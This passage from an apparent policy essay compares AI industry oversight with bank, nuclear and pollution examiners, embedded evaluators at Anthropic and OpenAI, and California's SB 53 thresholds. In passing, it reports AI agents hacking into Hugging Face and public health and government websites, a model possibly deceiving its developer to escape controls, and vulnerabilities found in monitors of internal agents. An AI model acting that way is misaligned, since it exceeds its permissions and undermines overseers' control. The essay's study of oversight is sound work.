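Carpenter's best-known work is on the Food and Drug Administration. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company contacted the agency about 50 times. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that their medicines were effective as well as safe. By 1984 the agency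 had reviewed about 3,400 older products and found just over 1,000 of them ineffective, which would be unlikely if the industry controlled it.

Carpenter attributes much of the drug agency's independence to its reputation among doctors and scientists, which its staff had strong reasons to protect. The law also helped by putting the burden of proof on the company, which had the facts and could not sell a drug until it produced them. An AI regulator could copy that rule more easily than the reputation, because researchers don't yet agree on what would prove a model safe. The drug agency is not immune to influence, either. Industry fees now pay for more than half of its work on human drugs, and large clinical trials favour companies that can afford them.

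### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors had assembled about $210 million for American politics by mid-February 2026, nine months before the midterm elections. The largest fund, Leading the Future, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It is a *super PAC*, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put $65 million into groups active in state elections, according to *The New York Times*. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

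These sums are small for the donors. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million in less than three hours. If a law threatened a large part of that revenue, the company could spend many times more and still use only a small share of its revenue.

But the money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future wanted a single federal standard in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI. Public First Action was on the other side. A monopolist would have had no rival to pay for the opposing campaign, so this is some evidence that market structure affects which laws pass. That is less reassuring for people who distrust the whole industry, because both sides depended on money from AI companies or their investors.

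### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into other people's systems. An internal team and an external auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes the problems.

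Görgen's main criticism is that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement, but did not say what they would be. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

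*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the signatories accepted when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last promise is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has set a date by which the auditors must finish their work.

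These arrangements provide only part of what accountability requires. An auditor may obtain the facts, and a board can dismiss a chief executive, but shareholders choose the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he decides who sits on the board that judges his compliance. Outsiders cannot force any of the six companies to act on a bad report.

The White House AI task force may not want to bind these firms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October that the task force's job included preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz.

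All this fits corrosive capture but does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving it. Trump had his own reasons to resist new rules, including his wish to keep America ahead in AI, and might have offered the companies a voluntary agreement without any lobbying. At least one signatory was publicly asking for more regulation than it got. The accord is better evidence for von Thun's complaint that voluntary commitments have "no real bite" than for his claim that they show capture.

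The accord could still lead to the kind of capture that Sacks fears. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves room for its measures to become law. Congress might then make every developer follow rules that six of the industry's largest companies had written for themselves.

A separate federal process for reviewing frontier models has a similar weakness. The administration keeps the framework for these reviews confidential. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. A new company that can't see the framework can hardly prepare for a review or contest the result.

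### Who would gain from a slower frontier

The campaign to slow AI development is a harder case, because some of the companies say they want to restrain themselves. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with support from two AI policy nonprofits. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Scott (2026) reports in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that more than 1,300 people had signed by September. Scott objects that the plan could make the companies building these systems "indispensable to defining the dangers" and to writing the rules.

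In September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take control of computers across the internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

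*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of frontier AI development generally. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

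Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, welcomes the admission that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and would be open to revision as soon as they got in its way. Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, said his company would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

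Amodei's earlier reply to this kind of criticism was that rules with high thresholds slow the leaders and help their challengers. Whether a waiting period would do so depends on what triggers it. Suppose one laboratory is 120 days ahead of another and the law imposes a 75-day wait. If the wait applies only to the most capable model in the world, the leader waits and the follower does not, so the lead shrinks to 45 days. If it applies to every model above a fixed level of capability, both laboratories wait 75 days and the follower remains 120 days behind. A foreign laboratory that the law does not reach gains 75 days on the leader in either case.

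In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He could consistently hold that testing thresholds help challengers and that pacing keeps the current leaders ahead, since these are different policies. But then the reply about thresholds doesn't address Karpf's suspicion about pacing. A trigger that moved with the frontier would address it better, because the rule would burden Anthropic whenever it led.

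Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September plan. Their support is evidence against the charge that the plan favours Anthropic, since they would be unlikely to welcome a scheme that helped it at their expense. But their support doesn't answer Scott's charge, because a limit on the pace of competition could suit all the leading firms.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without the force of government behind them. His alternative, summarised in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is to hold companies liable when their products hack into websites, and to enforce the rules strictly enough that careless companies risk being "fined out of existence". He thinks they would then slow themselves down. This has two advantages over a speed limit: nobody has to decide how fast AI should advance, and there is less for the companies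 to design. But fines come too late when the damage is irreparable. A company able to weaken a testing law could presumably try to weaken a liability law too, though judges are harder to lobby than officials.

### A FINRA for AI

Since July 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting to plan an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Görgen, they hope to launch it by early 2027, and its work would include defining how companies report incidents. The obvious American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers.

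FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members, but it does not depend on their goodwill because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its more than 3,000 member firms, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. This arrangement uses industry knowledge and spares taxpayers the cost, while leaving final authority with a public agency.

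Self-regulation in the US securities industry has a mixed record. FINRA can impose serious penalties. In 2021 it ordered the broker Robinhood to pay about $70 million. But its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed badly when its most powerful members shared an interest. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied prices on the association's Nasdaq market, which dealers quoted in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to enforce its own rules and had given the dealers too much influence. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on supervision, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle customers' claims.

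Two outsiders with public price data discovered the problem, and a government agency forced the association to change. An AI authority might have neither kind of help. Görgen reports that Altman told his employees the laboratories would have to create the body without the government. The companies' handling of incidents so far also gives little reason to let them define the reporting rules. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents that left this one out.

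The small number of companies is another difficulty. FINRA can expel one of its thousands of members without much disturbance. A body with three members would lose a third of its membership and probably much of its budget, and the expelled company would still have its models. The three companies could also use the body's authority to agree on limits that protected their profits. Competition law restricts such agreements between rivals, which is one reason Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need government support.

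Congress could remove some of these weaknesses by making membership compulsory for frontier developers, requiring a public agency to approve the rules, and giving outsiders a majority on the board. It would also have to let that agency act directly, as the SEC did with the Nasdaq dealers, when members protected one another.

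## Inspectors and auditors inside AI companies

Someone has to check whether AI companies follow the rules, whoever writes them. Outsiders who test a finished model learn little about how its developer trained it or what the staff are doing with newer models. Governments station their own examiners inside banks and nuclear power plants, and Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. The strength of that precedent depends on who appoints and pays the examiners, what they may see, whom they report to, and what happens after a bad finding.

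### Resident examiners in banks and power plants

American bank examiners work for public agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks. Large banks pay compulsory fees towards this work, but they cannot choose their examiners or withhold the money after a harsh report. An examiner can read any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath. *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) explains that examiners assess whether a bank follows safe and sound practices as well as whether it complies with written rules. They can therefore object to a reckless set of loans that breaks no written rule.

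Bank examiners report to their own agency, which keeps the results confidential. The agency usually starts by telling the bank's managers privately what to fix. If they don't fix it, the agency can issue a binding order, fine the bank, remove executives or, in extreme cases, close the bank. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at about $1.95 trillion. It lifted the cap in 2025.

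The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two to each site, for no more than seven years each. Fees from the plants' owners cover most of the commission's budget. Federal regulations require plants to give inspectors a free office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission publishes most of its inspection reports. It can fine a plant or shut it down. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

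On-site examiners can still miss serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. *The New York Times* reported that about 110 government examiners worked inside the bank, but none in that office. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had allowed the plant to run several weeks past an inspection deadline, and its inspector general concluded that this was largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

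Resident examination suits an industry with few large firms, because every firm needs its own team. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and only the largest have permanent teams of examiners. Examiners visit small banks every 12 to 18 months. A team of 30 at each of six frontier AI developers would take 180 people. Covering 5,000 developers the same way would take 150,000, far more than any government could find with the right skills. With few companies, examiners can also learn each one's systems and compare it with its rivals. But examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see things its way, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its inspectors.

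### Do examined banks take fewer risks?

The effect of examiners' work is hard to measure because they spend most of their time at banks that are large, complicated or already in trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as though supervision caused the trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses geography to avoid this problem. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and each district's staff supervise the banking companies headquartered there, paying extra attention to the largest. A company with $50 billion in assets might rank second in one district and fifteenth in another. It would get more attention where it ranked second, for a reason unrelated to its conduct.

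In 2016 the three economists reported in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, that the five largest companies in a district received 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than companies of similar size outside the top five. They then matched top-ranked companies with similar lower-ranked ones. The companies that got more supervision made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. These companies grew no more slowly and were no less profitable.

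This is encouraging for people who fear that inspection would cripple AI companies. But the economists were studying their own employer's work, and matching cannot rule out every other difference between a region's biggest bank and an equally large one elsewhere. Banks also fail too rarely for the study to show whether examiners prevent collapses, and an AI regulator would care most about even rarer events.

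### Who chooses the auditor

Private auditors could also do the inspecting. Many regulators rely on them, and the best evidence on when that works comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth could expect to lose the customer.

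*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories by lot, rather than letting the factories pick them, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

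Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Owners had reason to worry about an honest report because the regulator could close their factories.

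The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. The repeat measurements would be hard to copy in AI, because a technician can take a second reading at the same chimney but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would deceive its developer.

Competition among inspectors can make inspections more lenient when customers choose the inspector. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 vehicle-testing stations in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass and can switch stations if the cars fail. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The first finding is a correlation, because competitors weren't assigned to stations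 at random, but the second makes it fairly convincing that competition for customers explains the higher pass rates. An AI company that can choose among many evaluators is in much the same position as the drivers. Under the White House accord, six companies will hire their own auditors.

### Examiners who held back

Examiners at the New York Fed had ample legal powers and did not depend on banks for their jobs. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the examiners had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, described supervisors who deferred to the banks, were afraid to speak up and sought consensus until their warnings lost much of their force. One employee told him that they "saw the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

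Interviews after a disaster are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because people look for somebody to blame. But a later allegation was similar. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had posted to Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

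Beim's report is compatible with the study of supervisory hours. Examiners may make a typical bank a little safer and still fail to stop a danger that nearly all the big banks share, because they would have to tell a whole industry that it is wrong. Evaluators of frontier AI would often have to do the same.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to carry out the promise of embedded evaluation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR employees have company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent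 chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower publication rights.

Anthropic chose METR, so it has the power to pick its auditor that Gujarat took away from its factories, but it lacks the financial hold they had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. If Anthropic stopped working with METR, METR would lose access rather than income. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a milder form of the testing stations' problem.

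That assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, whereas a bank could not have dropped part of its examiners' review.

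Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The explanation is plausible, since the evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered and to list what they covered, so readers know the published evidence is incomplete, but they cannot check the central conclusion for themselves.

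Secrecy does less damage in banking because a bank examiner's report, though also confidential, goes unredacted to an agency that can give orders. METR has no such authority behind it and influences the company mainly through publicity, so each redaction takes away some of the little power it has.

Outside reviews can be published with less redaction than this. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of AI agents that might act against their developers' wishes. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it pointed out. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a competitor can learn more from how fast a company's models are improving, and why, than from how they misbehave.

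The arrangement's harshest critic is the newsletter writer SE Gyges, who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

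The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic has promised continuing access but no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. The point about staffing is also fair. JPMorgan is a much larger company, but its 110 examiners still missed the trades that mattered, and six people at Anthropic have to choose carefully where to look. The worry about closeness is reasonable too, since one member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Senior American bank examiners face a firmer rule, which bars them for a year from working for a bank they have recently examined.

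### What METR has published

METR's reports are a better test of its independence than its social ties are. They contain conclusions that Anthropic probably disliked, though METR has usually agreed with the company about the overall level of risk.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. It also objected that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research while people still do part of the work. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's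 release. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, so an auditor's criticism can have some effect even when no one can enforce it.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests on an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training.

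The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic has to satisfy only itself and anyone whose opinion it cares about, whereas a bank that had plausibly crossed a regulator's threshold would have to satisfy the regulator.

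According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's findings about acceleration worried researchers and led to calls for new regulation. Such pressure can be strong, especially on a company about to go public, but it is less reliable than a regulator's order.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raises a problem that better access would not solve. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. METR's experience supports this, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of auditing is premature, and that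 safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Bank examiners also use judgment, but they can draw on a century of bank failures.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-like access too. Two months later, the company announced a narrower arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations, each with a defined task.

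Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error. Transluce, whose researchers found OpenAI's agents on US government websites, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role is close to contract work.

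Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The work lasts six weeks from early December. The two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in 2027 but haven't agreed on the details, so OpenAI could drop an evaluator it disliked by not inviting it back.

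Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions and will not let it publish results about models that exist only inside the company. That is a serious gap, because OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face involved such a model. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reporting to the committee is closer to banking practice than publishing a redacted report, since the committee can press the company's managers to act. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and no public authority receives the complete findings.

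Conversations with employees are another weak point. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, they must involve the company before any substantial conversation, so an employee with a concern has to accept that the company will hear about it. At nuclear plants, by contrast, staff are not even allowed to announce that an inspector has arrived. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators also lack access to OpenAI's internal messages.

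OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some caution is reasonable, because every outsider with full access could leak a model or a trade secret. But the company had dismissed three safety employees in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to withdraw it quietly.

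Earlier work at OpenAI shows that outsiders can find flaws but cannot be sure they are fixed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood up to 21 July, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. In the new pilots, evaluators will also have to wait before publishing some findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first. Such delays are normal in computer security, where early publication helps attackers, but they work best if somebody outside the company can set the deadline.

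### Which features the AI arrangements have

Evidence from other industries suggests that examiners do better when the company cannot choose or reward them, when they have enough time, when someone checks their work, and when a bad finding has consequences. The AI arrangements meet only some of these conditions.

| Feature | Bank and nuclear examiners | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
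|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner | Public agency | Lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| Who pays | Companies, through compulsory fees | Central fund | Not Anthropic, which supplied free tokens | Not OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
| Right to information | Set by law | Pollution measurements | Broad, but Anthropic can limit it | Limited, and OpenAI decides on requests |
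| Check on the examiner's work | The agency reviews it | Repeat measurements | Outsiders cannot see key evidence | OpenAI's board committee sees everything |
| Who can force a change | Public agency | Public agency | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI |

Unlike Gujarat's old auditors, METR and Transluce do not depend on fees from the company they examine, and they can tell the public when it restricts them. They are therefore less likely to write a report to please the company, but these advantages do little when a company withholds evidence or ignores the findings. Both arrangements provide some of the facts that accountability requires, but they impose no binding consequences.

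A public agency could supply most of what is missing without creating any new AI developers. It could charge frontier companies a levy, assign evaluators to them at random, receive the unredacted reports and order repairs. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies. Random assignment would require several competent groups to choose from, and there are now so few that METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency would also need people willing to tell the companies things they do not want to hear, which the New York Fed found difficult even with legal authority.

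## Legal duties that grow with size and capability

A public agency that examines AI companies needs a law that identifies which ones it may examine. Most recent AI laws do this by setting a threshold of size or capability and exempting companies below it from some or all duties. Legislators then do not have to decide how many developers there should be. If six companies are above the threshold, all six must publish their safety plans, and if they merge, the merged company must do so. Safety laws use thresholds to make the most powerful developers assess and reduce risks, whereas the EU's Digital Markets Act uses them to open markets to competitors.

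Thresholds also address Howard's complaint that rules keep newcomers out, provided the thresholds are set in the right place, which depends on what they measure.

### What to measure

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already keep audited accounts, and it shows roughly who can afford to comply. But it is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with a small AI team has plenty of revenue.

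The number of users shows how many people a single failure could affect, but it leaves out models that a company keeps for itself, such as the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. It also leaves out most use of open-weight models, because their developers cannot count the people who run them.

Training compute has been the most popular measure for frontier models. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons: compute is fairly easy to measure, it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, and the cost of large training runs automatically exempts small developers. A company also knows its planned compute before training starts, so a government can prepare for a model before it exists.

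Over time, a fixed compute threshold misses models it was meant to cover and covers models far behind the frontier. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the frontier at the time, and better methods then let developers reach the same capability with a third of the compute each year. After three years, a model as capable as those that worried legislators needs only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below the threshold. Meanwhile, if frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they reach about 10²⁸ operations, and the law still covers some models trained with less than a hundredth of the frontier's compute.

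Measured capability is the trigger closest to what the public cares about, but no one knows whether the duty applies until someone tests the model. A developer that expects the results to trigger the duty may prefer not to test thoroughly. A law can reduce this problem by using compute or spending to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what else they must do.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

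Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case against compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They propose that the law cover companies based on how much they spend on AI, and regulate each company's activities as a whole. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike a revenue test, this would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers.

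Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that performed better when given more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California's legislature had recently considered. Training compute had therefore become a less reliable guide to what a model could do.

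Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or let a model go on learning after its release. The law has to specify whether the compute used in each case counts toward the threshold. States could set different rules, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

Some dangers come from how an AI company is run rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. But a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can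 sensibly approve medicines one at a time.

Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating firms under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to spot.

This is a good argument about whom to regulate, but an agency that supervises a whole company still has to judge its models, deciding which to test and when to stop one. A spending threshold would also miss a developer that built a frontier model cheaply. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover. That is little reason to discount his proposal, because it would burden OpenAI more than its small competitors.

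### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute.

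A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

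SB 53 imposes some duties on small companies that train models above its compute line, contrary to Amodei's August post, which said that it and an earlier California bill "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. A company with $10 million in revenue that trains such a model must still publish a basic report on it, covering such things as its intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also respect the law's whistleblower protections and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

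Amodei is closer to the truth about the practical burden. The basic report would take a few hours to write, and only large developers face the law's civil penalties. Companies below the compute threshold have no duties under the law, whatever their revenue. But Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs.

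The bigger weakness is that SB 53 demands little of the large companies. They write their own frameworks and can weaken them if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That is a fair description of SB 53, since a company can comply fully with a poor plan.

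Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. It could qualify only if a model deceived OpenAI to escape controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could dispute that. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report an incident this alarming.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said the framework did not require them in that case. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and it will not identify which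 companies had reported problems.

To keep the law's thresholds current, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main open questions.

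### New York's version

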